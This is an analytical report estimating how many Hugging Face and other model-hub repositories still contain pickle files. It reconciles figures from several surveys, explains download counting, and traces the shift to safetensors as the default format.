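As a rough lower limit, 10% or 11% of today's repositories would contain pickle files if the 336,000 to 363,000 that had them in July 2024 had all kept them and nobody had uploaded any since. Some owners will have deleted theirs, but people have uploaded many more, including the 9,544 that Qin and colleagues found in recent popular repositories. The present share is therefore probably well above a tenth, but the data don't show how far above.

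### Hubs other than Hugging Face

Zhao and colleagues listed the 15 most popular model hubs in July 2024, with the number of models on each. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) later counted the repositories on five of them. Neither set of counts is broken down by file format.

| Hub | Zhao and colleagues, July 2024 | Siddiq and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
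| Hugging Face | 752,269 | 2,107,935 |
| Spark NLP | 41,346 | not included |
| OpenCSG | 26,187 | 192,556 |
| Kaggle | 5,932 | not included |
| ModelScope | 5,749 | 68,736 |
| OpenMMLab | 2,404 | 16 |
| PyTorch Hub | 52 | 26 |

The near-total drop in the count for OpenMMLab, a collection of computer vision software, is probably due to a difference in what was counted. Zhao and colleagues counted models, whereas Siddiq and colleagues counted repositories, and one OpenMMLab repository can hold a whole family of models. ModelScope, which belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba, grew about twelvefold between the two counts, so any count of its file formats from 2024 would be a poor guide to what it holds now.

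Siddiq and colleagues measured a risk related to pickle: custom code, meaning Python files that the user's computer runs when loading the model, if the user allows it. They found custom code in 1.74% of repositories on Hugging Face, 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, and in every repository on OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. This risk is separate from pickle because a model can keep its weights in safetensors and still come with Python files.

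They then searched those Python files for risky patterns with Semgrep, a program for checking source code. Its rule for pickles in PyTorch matched 1,557 times on Hugging Face, 328 times on OpenCSG, 283 times on ModelScope and 23 times on PyTorch Hub. These matches show that code on all four hubs handles pickles, but not how many models are pickles, since one program can match several times and most repositories have no custom code to search.

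Another problem with counting formats on OpenCSG is that a scan may count other hubs' files a second time. In 2024 the hub introduced a feature for copying repositories from other sites, and Siddiq and colleagues attribute a sudden jump in its numbers to bulk copying.

The file format used on some smaller hubs is fairly clear from their purpose. The ONNX Model Zoo, which had 1,720 models in July 2024, exists to distribute models in the ONNX format. Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, accepts models from many libraries, so the format can't be inferred in the same way. Civitai, where people share image generation models, is in neither list.

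These gaps limit what anyone can say about individual hubs, but they matter less for the share across all hubs, because Hugging Face is much larger than the others. It has 89% of the models in Zhao and colleagues' full list of 15 hubs, and 89% of the repositories in Siddiq and colleagues' list of five. If half the repositories on Hugging Face contained pickle, the share across those five hubs would be between 44% and 56%, depending on how many repositories on the other four contained it.

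## How common is pickle among heavily downloaded models?

In March 2025, about 45% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle file, according to Kellas and colleagues. Roughly 27% of these repositories had pickle and no safetensors copy. Pickle appears to be much less common in newer models. Qin and colleagues found it in only 9.3% of the popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

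Popular models should be counted separately because a percentage for the whole hub mostly describes models that hardly anyone loads. Hugging Face (2026) reported in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* that about half of its models had fewer than 200 total downloads each. The 200 most downloaded models, or 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

### The most downloaded repositories in March 2024

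The tables by Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli imply that in March 2024, 38% of the model files in the 4,023 most downloaded repositories were pickle and 41% were safetensors.

Their 2-point margin of error for the share of files they called unsafe, 59%, would hold only for a random sample. The usual formula is z × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured share, n is the sample size, and z is 2.33 for 98% confidence. With p = 0.59 and n = 4,023, it gives 1.8 points, which they probably rounded to 2.

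The researchers took 4,023 repositories from the top of the download ranking rather than a random sample, so the percentage has no sampling error for that group. The margin-of-error formula can't be used to generalize the percentage to the other 551,732 repositories on the hub at the time.

The units also differ, because the n in the formula is a number of repositories and the 59% is a share of 22,834 files, or nearly six per repository. Owners of large models split the weights over many files, so those models count for more in a share of files. If one language model is stored as 30 safetensors files and ten small classifiers are stored as one pickle file each, pickle makes up 25% of the files but 91% of the repositories. Converting the 38% into a share of repositories would require knowing how the files were distributed among them.

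Leaving out GGUF files probably affected pickle's share too. GGUF repositories often hold the same model at several levels of compression, with a separate file for each. Every 1,000 GGUF files added to the count would have lowered pickle's share by about 1.5 percentage points.

### Ten measurements from 2023 to 2025

Kellas and colleagues counted repositories instead, at ten dates between January 2023 and March 2025. For the dates up to October 2023, they used two existing collections of Hugging Face data, PTMTorrent and HFCommunity. They made the last three measurements through the hub's API in August 2024, November 2024 and March 2025, which leaves a ten-month gap after October 2023.

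The researchers included repositories with at least 1,000 downloads in the month, which they treated as a rough sign of real-world use. At the first date 2,296 repositories qualified, and at the last 16,661 did, or about 1% of the models on the hub. The researchers checked only the latest version of each repository, so one whose owner had deleted its pickle files counted as free of pickle, even though its Git history would normally still hold them.

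The researchers sorted files by extension, so they may have counted some `.bin` files that aren't pickles. A later step in the same study provides a check. They ran the files from the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories through fickling, a Trail of Bits program that traces what a pickle would do without loading it. This worked for 1,426 repositories, or 95%. The other 74 include some that failed to download, so the extensions were misleading for at most 5% of these repositories. The check didn't cover mixed repositories.

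The table shows results for March 2025. Its last column is each group's share of downloads divided by its share of repositories, so 1.0 would mean that the group's repositories averaged as many downloads as repositories overall.

| What the repository contains | Share of repositories | Share of downloads | Downloads per repository, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle, no safetensors | 26.6% | 19.1% | 0.7 |
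| Pickle and safetensors | 18.3% | 61.4% | 3.4 |
| Safetensors only | 33.9% | 12.7% | 0.4 |
| GGUF | 17.3% | 5.0% | 0.3 |
| Remainder | 3.9% | 1.8% | 0.5 |

The first two rows add up to the headline figure of 44.9% of repositories with pickle, and the second and third add up to 52.2% with safetensors. So by March 2025, safetensors was more common than pickle among popular repositories. Zhao and colleagues had not found this for the hub as a whole eight months earlier.

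Mixed repositories made up less than a fifth of the group but received more than three fifths of the downloads. A likely reason is that older models became popular as pickles before safetensors existed, and someone later added a safetensors copy. Estimates of pickle's share of downloads depend heavily on how these repositories are counted.

Some of these repositories may not contain pickled weights. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose only pickle file stored the training settings. They don't report how often this happens, so the share of popular repositories that offer pickled weights is below 44.9% by an unknown amount.

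### Is the pickle-only share 21% or 27%?

Kellas and colleagues give three inconsistent figures for the share of repositories that have only pickle files. In their discussion of the results, they write that 21% of models are still exclusively in pickle, but their chart shows 26.6%. They also say they drew the 1,500 repositories for fickling from 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which is 27.3% of 16,661 repositories.

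About 27% is a better figure than 21%. The chart shows 26.6%, and the count of 4,553 repositories gives a share less than a percentage point away, while 21% would mean only about 3,500 repositories. The chart's figure also fits the rest of the data, because 26.6% and 18.3% add up to 44.9%.

The 21% could be left over from an earlier draft, or it could be the share of repositories with pickle and no other format. In the second case, both figures could be right. Popular repositories often include a TensorFlow or ONNX copy of the model, and the chart has only two groups for repositories with pickle. Its "pickle only" group must therefore include repositories that have both pickle and ONNX, for example, unless the researchers excluded them. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain why they also call the 4,553 repositories pickle-only.

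Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were pickle-only, about the same share as among other models. More than 500 pickle-only models came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia or Intel, so inexperienced uploaders aren't the only ones using the format.

### How Hugging Face counts a download

Download counts may measure exposure better than repository counts because they give more weight to models that people use, but this depends on what the hub counts as a download.

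A repository may contain dozens of files, and someone who downloads all of them should count once. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub therefore counts requests only for certain "query files". By default, these are mainly `config.json`, a text file that holds a model's settings, but also `config.yaml`, `hyperparams.yaml` and `meta.yaml`. A library's developers can choose different query files for models made with it. For Nvidia's NeMo, for example, every file ending in `.nemo` counts.

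For most models, the download counter goes up by one when a program requests the model's settings, whether the program then loads a pickle file, a safetensors file or nothing.

The hub counts both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which fetch only information about it, such as its size and version. When a program loads a model that is already on the computer, Hugging Face's Python software normally sends a HEAD request to check whether the saved copy is current, and this counts as another download. A program that restarted every 43 minutes and made one such check each time would take a model past 1,000 downloads in 30 days, enough to qualify for the survey by Kellas and colleagues.

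The counter can also miss people who do download the weights. According to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, code that requests only the weights file, without the query file, doesn't increase the count. Some companies also run their own mirrors of the hub, and if a mirror downloads a model once and distributes it to a thousand employees, Hugging Face may count only one download.

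The hub has a separate rule for GGUF and counts each request for a `.gguf` file, so copying a whole repository with eight of them adds eight downloads. But someone who runs a GGUF model at home usually downloads one file and keeps using it without contacting the hub again, while a server that loads a safetensors model through Hugging Face's software may contact the hub every time it starts. GGUF's 5.0% share of downloads is therefore a poor guide to how much people use it.

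Finally, Hugging Face's all-time download totals sometimes go down. Users in another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, noticed this for several models. An all-time count shouldn't fall, so Hugging Face may have corrected its figures, but outsiders can't tell what changed.

### Which file does a program take from a mixed repository?

Most people load a language model by giving its name to Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for running models. The library first requests `config.json`, which specifies the model's architecture, and the hub counts this request as a download. Current versions then look for weights in safetensors format, either as a single `model.safetensors` or as an index that lists several parts, and try `pytorch_model.bin` only if they find neither. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, also prefers safetensors.

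An ordinary user of a mixed repository therefore never receives the pickle, let alone loads it. There are exceptions:

- A user can tell Transformers to take the pickle by setting `use_safetensors=False`.
- An old installation without the safetensors library takes the pickle automatically.
- Some programs ask for `pytorch_model.bin` by name.
- Someone who copies the entire repository gets both files, though they may only ever load one.

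No published figure shows how common these exceptions are, though Hugging Face must have the data for at least some models. To count Diffusers downloads, it uses requests for `model_index.json` and for any `.safetensors`, `.ckpt` or `.bin` file at the top level of the repository. Because this rule works on file names, the company could count requests for each format separately, but it publishes only the total.

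### What "2.1 billion downloads" can mean

Kellas and colleagues write that people download repositories with pickle models over 2.1 billion times a month. This total appears to combine over 400 million downloads of pickle-only repositories with 1.70 billion downloads of mixed ones.

The sum is probably wrong, because the 1.70 billion seems to include the pickle-only repositories already. In their text, Kellas and colleagues assign that number to repositories with both formats. But the caption of the chart it comes from describes the same line as repositories with at least one pickle model. The percentages in the earlier table make it possible to test the two readings:

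| Repositories | Share of downloads | If 1.70 billion is mixed only | If 1.70 billion is everything with pickle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle-only | 19.1% | 530 million | 400 million |
| Mixed | 61.4% | 1.70 billion | 1.30 billion |
| All with pickle | 80.5% | 2.23 billion | 1.70 billion |
| All popular repositories | 100% | 2.77 billion | 2.11 billion |

The last column almost exactly matches the "over 400 million" figure for pickle-only repositories. The other reading gives 530 million, which is too high to fit that description. It also gives 2.23 billion for all repositories with pickle, compared with 2.1 billion in the paper.

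If the caption is right, repositories with pickle had about 1.7 billion monthly downloads, and the published figure of 2.1 billion includes downloads of pickle-only repositories twice. The total for all popular repositories in the survey, including those without pickle, is coincidentally also about 2.1 billion.

Even the corrected number is a poor measure of how often people load pickles, because it counts requests to any repository that contains one. Some of those counted requests fetched nothing, and many of the rest came from programs that then fetched the safetensors copy.

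Between 19.1% and 80.5% of downloads involved a pickle file. The lower figure is the share of downloads that went to pickle-only repositories, and the upper one also counts every download from a mixed repository. The true share is probably much closer to the lower figure, given how Transformers chooses files. For example, if one in ten downloads from mixed repositories involved the pickle, the total would be 25%.

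The lower end is more useful for judging exposure, because anyone who wants the PyTorch weights from a pickle-only repository has to open a pickle. The corresponding 400 million counts requests, many of them from programs that already had the file, but each of those programs would normally load the pickle again when it started.

A few repositories can change any figure measured as a share of downloads. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, analysed the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top ten had 24.8% of the sample's downloads and the top 100 had 53.4%. One model, `all-MiniLM-L6-v2`, had 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1%. This small model turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings.

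Kellas and colleagues used a pickle of that model in their tests, so its repository contained one in 2025. If the pickle is still there and the owner were to delete it but leave a safetensors copy, the share of downloads going to repositories with pickle would drop by about nine percentage points in Friedman's sample, although nearly all users would keep loading the same safetensors file. The share of repositories with pickle would fall by one in 3,000.

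Applegate and Kellas summarise the ten measurements as a rise from 500 million monthly downloads of pickle repositories to 2.1 billion. If only the later figure counts pickle-only repositories twice, the real rise was to 1.7 billion, or 3.4 times the starting level. If both figures do, downloads grew faster than that, because few repositories had safetensors in January 2023 and the double count would have nearly doubled the first figure.

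Downloads of repositories with pickle rose, as Kellas and colleagues say, but the number of repositories that met the threshold also grew sevenfold. Some of that growth may come from the switch to the hub's API after 2023, if the two older collections had missed some popular models. Downloads of repositories with pickle would be expected to rise on a fast-growing hub where owners rarely delete old files, so the increase doesn't show that developers were choosing pickle more often.

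### Popular models created since July 2025

A more recent survey by Qin and colleagues uses almost the same threshold, more than 1,000 downloads a month, but includes only repositories created between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026. The researchers found pickle in 929 of these 10,023 repositories, or 9.3%.

The fall from 44.9% to 9.3% is too large to come from the change in method. Qin and colleagues searched for more file types than Kellas and colleagues did, including NeMo archives, which should raise their result. They also removed 580 files that turned out not to need pickle, which lowers it. Even if each had been in a separate repository with no other pickle, including them would raise the share only to 15%.

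The choice of repositories explains the gap better. The 2025 survey includes models from the years when pickle was the normal way to save PyTorch weights, and Qin and colleagues left all of those out. Their 9.3% reflects only what people who recently published a popular model chose to upload, so it doesn't measure the share of today's popular models that contain pickle. The two surveys therefore don't show a drop from 45% to 9% in a little over a year.

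New repositories are also included only if they gain downloads quickly. One created in June 2026 had at most a few weeks to reach 1,000 monthly downloads, which favours releases from well-known companies. Models that spread slowly through a small research field are more likely to be missing.

The 929 repositories contained 9,544 pickle files, about ten each, so counting files would make pickle look more widespread than it is. Qin and colleagues don't say how many of the repositories also had safetensors. Their 9.3% is therefore comparable to the earlier survey's 44.9% for any pickle, and the share of new popular models with only pickle could be anything up to 9.3%.

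Some very popular new repositories contained pickle files. The most downloaded was from OpenAI, with 7.2 million downloads a month. Others included one from IBM's Granite family with 2.6 million and one from Nvidia with 1.5 million. Qin and colleagues use these figures to show how popular pickle-based models are, but Hugging Face counts downloads by repository, so the 7.2 million includes everyone who used the OpenAI repository without using its pickle files.

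No measured figure from 2026 covers all popular repositories, old and new, but combining the two surveys gives a rough guess. If every repository in the March 2025 survey is still popular and has kept its files, adding the newer ones gives about 8,400 repositories with pickle out of 26,700, or 32%. If half of the older repositories, regardless of format, have since fallen below 1,000 downloads, the share is 25%.

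Neither calculation accounts for repositories created between March and July 2025, older ones that have become popular since, or owners who have deleted their pickles. A share between a quarter and a third is plausible for mid-2026. A better estimate would require a new count of all popular repositories.

One study, Guo (2026), has a suitable design. Presented at a conference in October 2026, it analyzed 41 serialization formats on Hugging Face using 39 snapshots of 10,000 models each. The snapshots contain 56,533 different models in total, so the average model appears in about seven of them. This should make it possible to distinguish owners changing the files in a repository from new repositories replacing old ones. Existing surveys mix these two changes together. The abstract gives no percentages.

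## How has the share changed since safetensors became the default?

The share of Hugging Face repositories that contain pickle has fallen since safetensors came out, but the number has risen. About 60% of repositories contained pickle in March 2023 and about 50% in July 2024. The hub grew so fast over those 16 months that the number with pickle still rose from about 89,000 to at least 336,000. The share fell because new repositories contained pickle less often than old ones. Some owners of older repositories added a safetensors copy, but they almost never deleted the pickle.

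### How safetensors became the default

Hugging Face released the first version of safetensors on 23 September 2022, according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025). For the next year, the Transformers library still saved models as pickle files by default. Casey and Santos, a co-author of the 2025 paper, also worked on the 2024 study of the most downloaded repositories.

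Hugging Face deliberately changed how Transformers loads models before changing how it saves them, because a safetensors file is useless to someone whose software can't open it. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the plan was to test and audit the format, then include the safetensors library in every installation of Transformers. Hugging Face would change the saving format a few months later, when enough users had software that could read the new files.

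Transformers 4.30.0, released in mid-2023, made safetensors a core dependency, so anyone who installed that version could open safetensors files (Hugging Face, *github huggingface/transformers v4.30.0*). It also began loading safetensors files by default when a repository had both formats.

In November 2023, version 4.35.0 of the Transformers library made safetensors the default format for PyTorch models saved with `save_pretrained`, its standard function for saving models. According to Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.35.0*, users who still wanted a pickle had to set `safe_serialization=False`.

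Transformers 5 removed that setting. Hugging Face listed the change as "remove non-safe serialization" in the notes for a release candidate. Hugging Face (2026) published the final version on 26 January 2026. Diffusers has also saved models as safetensors by default since 2023, though its 2025 versions still let users choose pickle.

| Date | Change | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | first release of safetensors | people who chose to use it |
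| November 2022 | first recorded use of the conversion bot | existing repositories |
| Mid-2023 | Transformers 4.30.0 prefers safetensors | loading |
| November 2023 | Transformers 4.35.0 saves safetensors by default | newly saved models |
| January 2026 | Transformers 5 can no longer save pickled weights | newly saved models |
| April 2026 | safetensors joins the PyTorch Foundation | ownership |

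The PyTorch Foundation (2026) announced the last of these changes on 8 April, and now hosts safetensors alongside PyTorch. The move did not change PyTorch's save function, `torch.save`, which still uses pickle. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* describes a change to the default for loading, but that affects how dangerous a pickle is rather than how many people make one.

### Pickles that the new default didn't prevent

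The November 2023 change applied only to the `save_pretrained` function in Transformers. Calling `torch.save` directly still produces a pickle, as does calling `save_pretrained` in an older version of the library.

Related libraries had to make their own changes. Sentence Transformers, which turns text into lists of numbers for comparison, kept saving some parts of its models only as `pytorch_model.bin`. A developer later proposed on GitHub that all the remaining parts, including an extra layer in the multilingual model LaBSE, be saved as safetensors by default. Before such a change, a repository could hold a model's main weights in safetensors and one small layer in pickle.

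Transformers still automatically adds one kind of pickle file, `training_args.bin`, which stores the training settings. A new repository can therefore contain pickle even if its owner never changed a default. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026), a paper about detecting malicious pickles, notes that `training_args.bin` files are very common.

The same releases of Transformers also changed how many files a model takes up, which affects any measure of format share that counts files. Transformers splits a model that exceeds a size limit into several files, called shards. Version 4.35.0 lowered the limit, so large models took up more safetensors files. Transformers 5 raised it from 5 GB to 50 GB, according to Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 5.0.0*. An example model of about 29 GB in Hugging Face's *Loading models* would need at least six files under the 5 GB limit but now fits in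 one.

So a count of files could show the growth of safetensors speeding up in late 2023 and slowing in 2026 even if people uploaded the same models in the same formats throughout. Counting repositories avoids this problem.

### What happened in older repositories

To study how owners of existing models responded to safetensors, Casey and colleagues retrieved a list of 996,939 model repositories on Hugging Face in August 2024. They kept those that were created before September 2022, were last changed in 2024, and contained at least one model file. Only 1,034 met all three conditions, and they excluded two of those because access required permission, which left 1,032.

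Git stores each change to a repository as a commit. The 1,032 repositories had 17,773 commits, of which 4,889 added or changed files with a model extension. The researchers retrieved the repository as it stood after each of these commits and identified the file formats from the files' contents.

Of the 4,889 commits that changed model files, 418 (9%) added safetensors files. This percentage can understate how quickly owners adopted the format, because an owner needs only one commit to add a safetensors copy but may have made dozens of others while training and correcting the model.

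The paper contains enough information to estimate the share of repositories instead. Casey and colleagues report that 394 repositories, or 98.7% of those that used the conversion bot, still had their old PyTorch files afterward. About 399 repositories must therefore have used the bot, which is 39% of the 1,032. Even if each commit made without the bot was in a different repository, the share with safetensors would be only about 40%.

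Of the 418 commits, 400 (95.7%) merged one of the bot's proposals. The other 18 include three from late September 2022, when a contributor to the safetensors project added the format to the repositories of two well-known language models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Most of the 18 came after November 2023. This may be because owners who updated a model with the new version of Transformers would have produced a safetensors file without having to choose the format, but 18 commits are too few to show this.

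All but about five of the 399 repositories still had their old PyTorch files, so conversion turned pickle-only repositories into mixed ones. This would lower a count of pickle-only repositories by nearly 400 but hardly change a count of all repositories that contain pickle.

Casey and colleagues also looked at the formats in each repository after its last commit of each year. PyTorch's pickle-based format was the most common every year from 2019 to 2024, but safetensors started to become more common in 2023. They write that safetensors is replacing PyTorch's format and the number of PyTorch files is falling.

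Saying that safetensors is replacing pickle is misleading if almost everyone keeps the old file. When the owner of a repository with one pickle file adds one safetensors file, pickle's share of the files drops from 100% to 50%, but the pickle file is still there. The fall in the number of PyTorch files may also be due to how they are counted. A repository with no changes to its model files in a given year would be missing from that year's count, even though people could still download its pickle file.

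### Why these repositories aren't typical

The 39% can't be applied to older repositories in general, because the sample favours those that adopted safetensors. It includes only repositories that changed in 2024, and merging the bot's proposal to add a safetensors copy counts as a change. If an owner uploaded two models in 2021 and made no further changes except to merge such a proposal into one of them in 2024, only that one would be in the sample.

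This could have had a large effect. Of the 400 conversions, 131, or about a third, happened on 27 March 2024 alone. Casey and colleagues suggest that Hugging Face had released a new version of the conversion tool, because the security firm HiddenLayer had shown in February how an attacker could hijack it. The tool opened pickles with PyTorch's ordinary loader, so a malicious model could attack it. A new version might explain a burst of proposals, but it is unlikely that 131 owners independently accepted one on the same day. More likely, a few people with access to many repositories merged them together.

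The sample also leaves out repositories that their owners had abandoned before 2024 or deleted before the researchers made their list. Abandoned repositories matter when counting pickle files because people can still download them, and nobody maintains them or converts their files.

The sample also doesn't include any repository created after safetensors came out, so it can show what some owners did with older models but not which format people chose for new ones. Even for the older models, it can't show whether safetensors adoption varied with age, because Hugging Face began recording creation dates only in March 2022 and dated all older repositories 2 March 2022.

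### Who accepted the bot's proposals?

Anyone can use the conversion bot on any public repository, even if they have no connection with its owner. The user enters the repository's address on a web page, and the bot loads the PyTorch file and writes its weights to a new file called `model.safetensors`. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can merge, close or ignore.

Casey and colleagues collected 43,596 of these proposals from 35,094 repositories, the earliest dated 7 November 2022. Owners had merged 13.9% of them, or about 6,100, and 83.5% were still open. The remaining 2.6% had presumably been closed without merging.

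The hub had nearly a million model repositories in August 2024. The bot's proposals by then were equivalent to 3.5% of that total, and the merged ones to about 0.6%. If the 2025 figure of over 700,000 safetensors models is right, merged proposals account for less than 1% of them. Nearly all the rest must have come from people who uploaded safetensors files themselves, or from later conversions.

The bot made 95.7% of the safetensors commits in the sample of 1,032 repositories. It had a much bigger role there than on the hub as a whole, mainly because the sample contained only old models. People who published a new model after November 2023 usually did not need the bot, since Transformers already saved their weights as safetensors.

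Owners merged 93% of the proposals from Hugging Face staff, while 84.3% of those from everyone else stayed open. Judging from the two groups' figures, staff made only about 1% of all proposals, so excluding them would lower the share merged from 13.9% to about 13%.

Casey and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that staff trust the tool and other developers either distrust it or don't want to use it, but differences in repository access are at least as plausible an explanation. A staff member can request a conversion in a repository the company manages and then merge it themselves, while a stranger's proposal may go to an owner who hasn't looked at the repository in years. An open proposal therefore isn't evidence that anyone considered the change and rejected it.

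Owners merged 12.7% of the proposals made in 2023 and 30.6% of those made in 2024. The increase may not reflect a big change in attitude, because the 2024 group must have been small for the overall share to be only 13.9%. If the few proposals from 2022 fared about as well as those from 2023, only about 7% of all proposals, or 2,900, were from 2024, and owners merged about 900 of them.

Staff could account for much of that increase. Roughly 400 of their proposals were merged in total, and if most were from 2024, they would make up nearly half of that year's merges, but Casey and colleagues don't break them down by year.

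### Why did some developers hesitate?

Casey and colleagues wanted to find out why owners left proposals open, so they read the 27 proposals, less than 0.1% of the total, that had at least two comments from people. These comments show what can go wrong with a conversion, but they are weak evidence about the tens of thousands of proposals that nobody discussed.

The main concern in those 27 was whether the new file worked. Developers wanted to test it before they merged it, and some found faults:

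- A corrupted file crashed when they loaded it.
- The tool had created the wrong files.
- The converted model performed worse than the original.
- One converted model produced the output of the ordinary model instead of the owner's refined version.

Hugging Face had warned of similar problems when it changed the default. In its notes for version 4.35.0, it asked users to report missing weights or completely wrong results from models they had saved in safetensors.

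Tied weights may be one cause of trouble. In many language models, the layer that takes in words and the layer that predicts them share one tensor. PyTorch's format can record that two names refer to the same numbers, but safetensors handles sharing differently, so the converter and the loader need special handling for those names. In one of the discussions, Hugging Face developers said the tool checks the converted model when it runs but does not compare its hidden states, the intermediate numbers inside the network.

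Casey and colleagues conclude that safetensors may sometimes harm a model's integrity. The complaints deserve investigation, but they don't show that the format itself changes weights. Safetensors stores the same numbers as a PyTorch file, so a mistake in converting or loading the file is a more likely cause. The researchers didn't reproduce the faults, which would be the way to identify the cause.

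If a repository keeps both formats, the two copies can also end up with different weights. If an owner retrains a model and updates only `pytorch_model.bin`, `model.safetensors` still has the old weights. Current versions of Transformers prefer safetensors, so users would get the old model without being told. Casey and colleagues recommend deleting the pickle after conversion, partly for this reason, but owners whose users have older software have a reason to keep it.

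Some developers didn't see the point of safetensors. When one questioned it, Hugging Face staff replied that anyone who gained permission to edit a company's weight files could attack everyone who used them. Another developer's reason for switching was that safetensors files load much faster in a web interface for running models. Users benefit from that speed every time they open a model, while better security makes no visible difference unless someone attacks them.

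Casey and colleagues also analysed 418 posts and code changes from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face. (This happens to equal the number of safetensors commits.) Many were practical questions about how to load, save or convert files. In one code change, a developer turned off safetensors because the model didn't support it. The researchers selected the Stack Overflow and GitHub results that most closely matched a search phrase, so these results can illustrate developers' problems but not show how common each problem is.

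### How can the share fall while the number rises?

Pickle's current share can be measured across everything stored on the hub or only across recent uploads. The two shares can be very different, and on a fast-growing hub they can give opposite impressions of whether pickle is disappearing.

Suppose a hub starts with 100,000 repositories, 80% of which contain pickle. After safetensors becomes the default, people delete nothing and add 900,000 repositories, only 20% of which contain pickle.

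| | Repositories | With pickle | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100,000 | 80,000 | 80% |
| New | 900,000 | 180,000 | 20% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 260,000 | 26% |

Pickle's share of the hub has dropped from 80% to 26% as uploaders have moved away from it. But the number of repositories with pickle has grown from 80,000 to 260,000, so a security team that has to check them all has more than three times as much work.

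The same arithmetic works backwards. Given two counts of everything stored, one can estimate the share among the repositories added in between:

share among new = (later number with pickle − earlier number with pickle) ÷ (later total − earlier total)

Splunk found pickle files in 89,354 of about 148,000 repositories in March 2023. A July 2024 count by Zhao and colleagues implies that 335,893 to 362,589 of 705,991 repositories had them. Between the two counts, the hub gained about 558,000 repositories, and the number with pickle files rose by 247,000 to 273,000. This suggests that 44% to 49% of the new repositories had pickle files, compared with about 60% of those on the hub in March 2023.

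This estimate is rough. If 20,000 of Splunk's 148,000 repositories were datasets, the range becomes 43% to 47%. Splunk also searched for fewer file extensions than Zhao and colleagues, so some of the apparent increase may be pickles that already existed in 2023. Correcting for that would lower the share among new repositories. Correcting for deletions would raise it, because for each old pickle repository that was deleted, one more of those remaining must be new.

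Most of those 16 months came before or shortly after the change in Transformers 4.35.0, so the estimate largely reflects uploads under the old default. A hub-wide count from 2025 or 2026 would show much more of the new default's effect.

### What are people uploading now?

The 9.3% that Qin and colleagues found among recent popular repositories would be a poor estimate for ordinary new uploads, most of which never reach 1,000 downloads a month, but it can serve as one of several assumptions for estimating the share across the whole hub. About 78% of the 3,273,389 repositories that Düzgün scanned in November 2026 must have appeared since July 2024, if few older ones have been removed. The table shows how the hub's overall share depends on the share among these newer repositories, assuming the older ones still have their pickles.

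| Pickle among newer repositories | Pickle across the hub | Repositories with pickle |
|---|---|---|
| 9.3%, as in Qin and colleagues' sample | 18% | about 590,000 |
| 20% | 26% | about 860,000 |
| 45%, close to the estimate for 2023–24 | 46% | about 1.5 million |

The first row is probably too low because many of the hub's less popular models are personal training runs, whose owners may upload everything their training program produced, including pickled settings. The last row is probably too high because far more people now use software that saves safetensors by default. Even if the first row is right, the number of repositories with pickle would have risen by well over half since July 2024.

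Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin reported very different figures in February 2026. They wrote that people had uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle files to Hugging Face in the previous two quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files. If both numbers are right, pickle files made up about 59% of uploads in the two formats. They see this as evidence that users still prefer pickle for its convenience and flexibility.

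The percentage of files that are pickles doesn't show how many models store their weights in pickle. When Transformers' training program saves a checkpoint, it typically writes the weights as safetensors, but saves the optimizer state, learning-rate schedule, random number generator state and training settings as four separate pickle files. Uploading ten such checkpoints adds ten safetensors files and 40 pickles to a repository, so 80% of those files are pickles even though all the weights are in safetensors.

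The upload figures may also be unreliable. Ohayon and colleagues don't explain how the files were counted. They attribute their statistics to Zhao and colleagues and to Kellas and colleagues, who mainly counted repositories rather than files uploaded each quarter. They cite the same two papers for a claim that Hugging Face has more than 1.5 million pickle-based models, which is over four times the maximum consistent with Zhao and colleagues' data for July 2024. That number may be the total for models in all formats. The upload figures are at best weak evidence that pickle files are still numerous, and they can't show how many new models have pickled weights.

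### A study that could measure the change directly

A snapshot study by Guo (2026) may give a better answer, but only its abstract is public so far. Guo presented the study on 6 October 2026 at OpenSSF Community Day Europe, an open-source security event.

The study covers 10,000 models at each of 39 dates. After the first date, another 46,533 models entered the study, about 1,200 at each later date. That is enough turnover for Guo to compare the formats of newly included models with those of the models they replaced, and to see how many of the models that stayed gained a safetensors file or lost their pickle file.

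The abstract doesn't explain how Guo chose the 10,000 models, which affects how far the results apply to the rest of the hub. If Guo chose the most downloaded models at each date, a model new to the sample could have been on the hub for years. The spacing of the dates also matters. If they were a month apart, the study would cover just over three years, which could be long enough to include uploads from before and after Transformers changed its default.

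## Which kinds of models still ship as pickle?

YOLO image detectors, flair's text taggers, pyannote's speech models and scikit-learn models still ship as pickle because their files contain Python objects that safetensors can't store. Many older sentence-embedding and speech models contain only tensors and could be converted to safetensors, but their pickle files are still on the hub. Large language models now usually ship as safetensors, though people who fine-tune them (train them further on their own data) often also upload a small pickle file of training settings. There is no recent count of pickle files by model category, so most of this evidence comes from samples and single cases.

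### Breakdowns by task and by library

The available count by task is Splunk's, from March 2023. It compared file types in the ten largest task categories on Hugging Face, including text generation, image classification, speech recognition and reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error). Splunk reported a "massive prevalence" of pickle across them, but its search left out safetensors, so it could compare pickle only with formats such as ONNX and Keras. The later surveys by Kellas and colleagues and Qin and colleagues sorted repositories by format but not by task.

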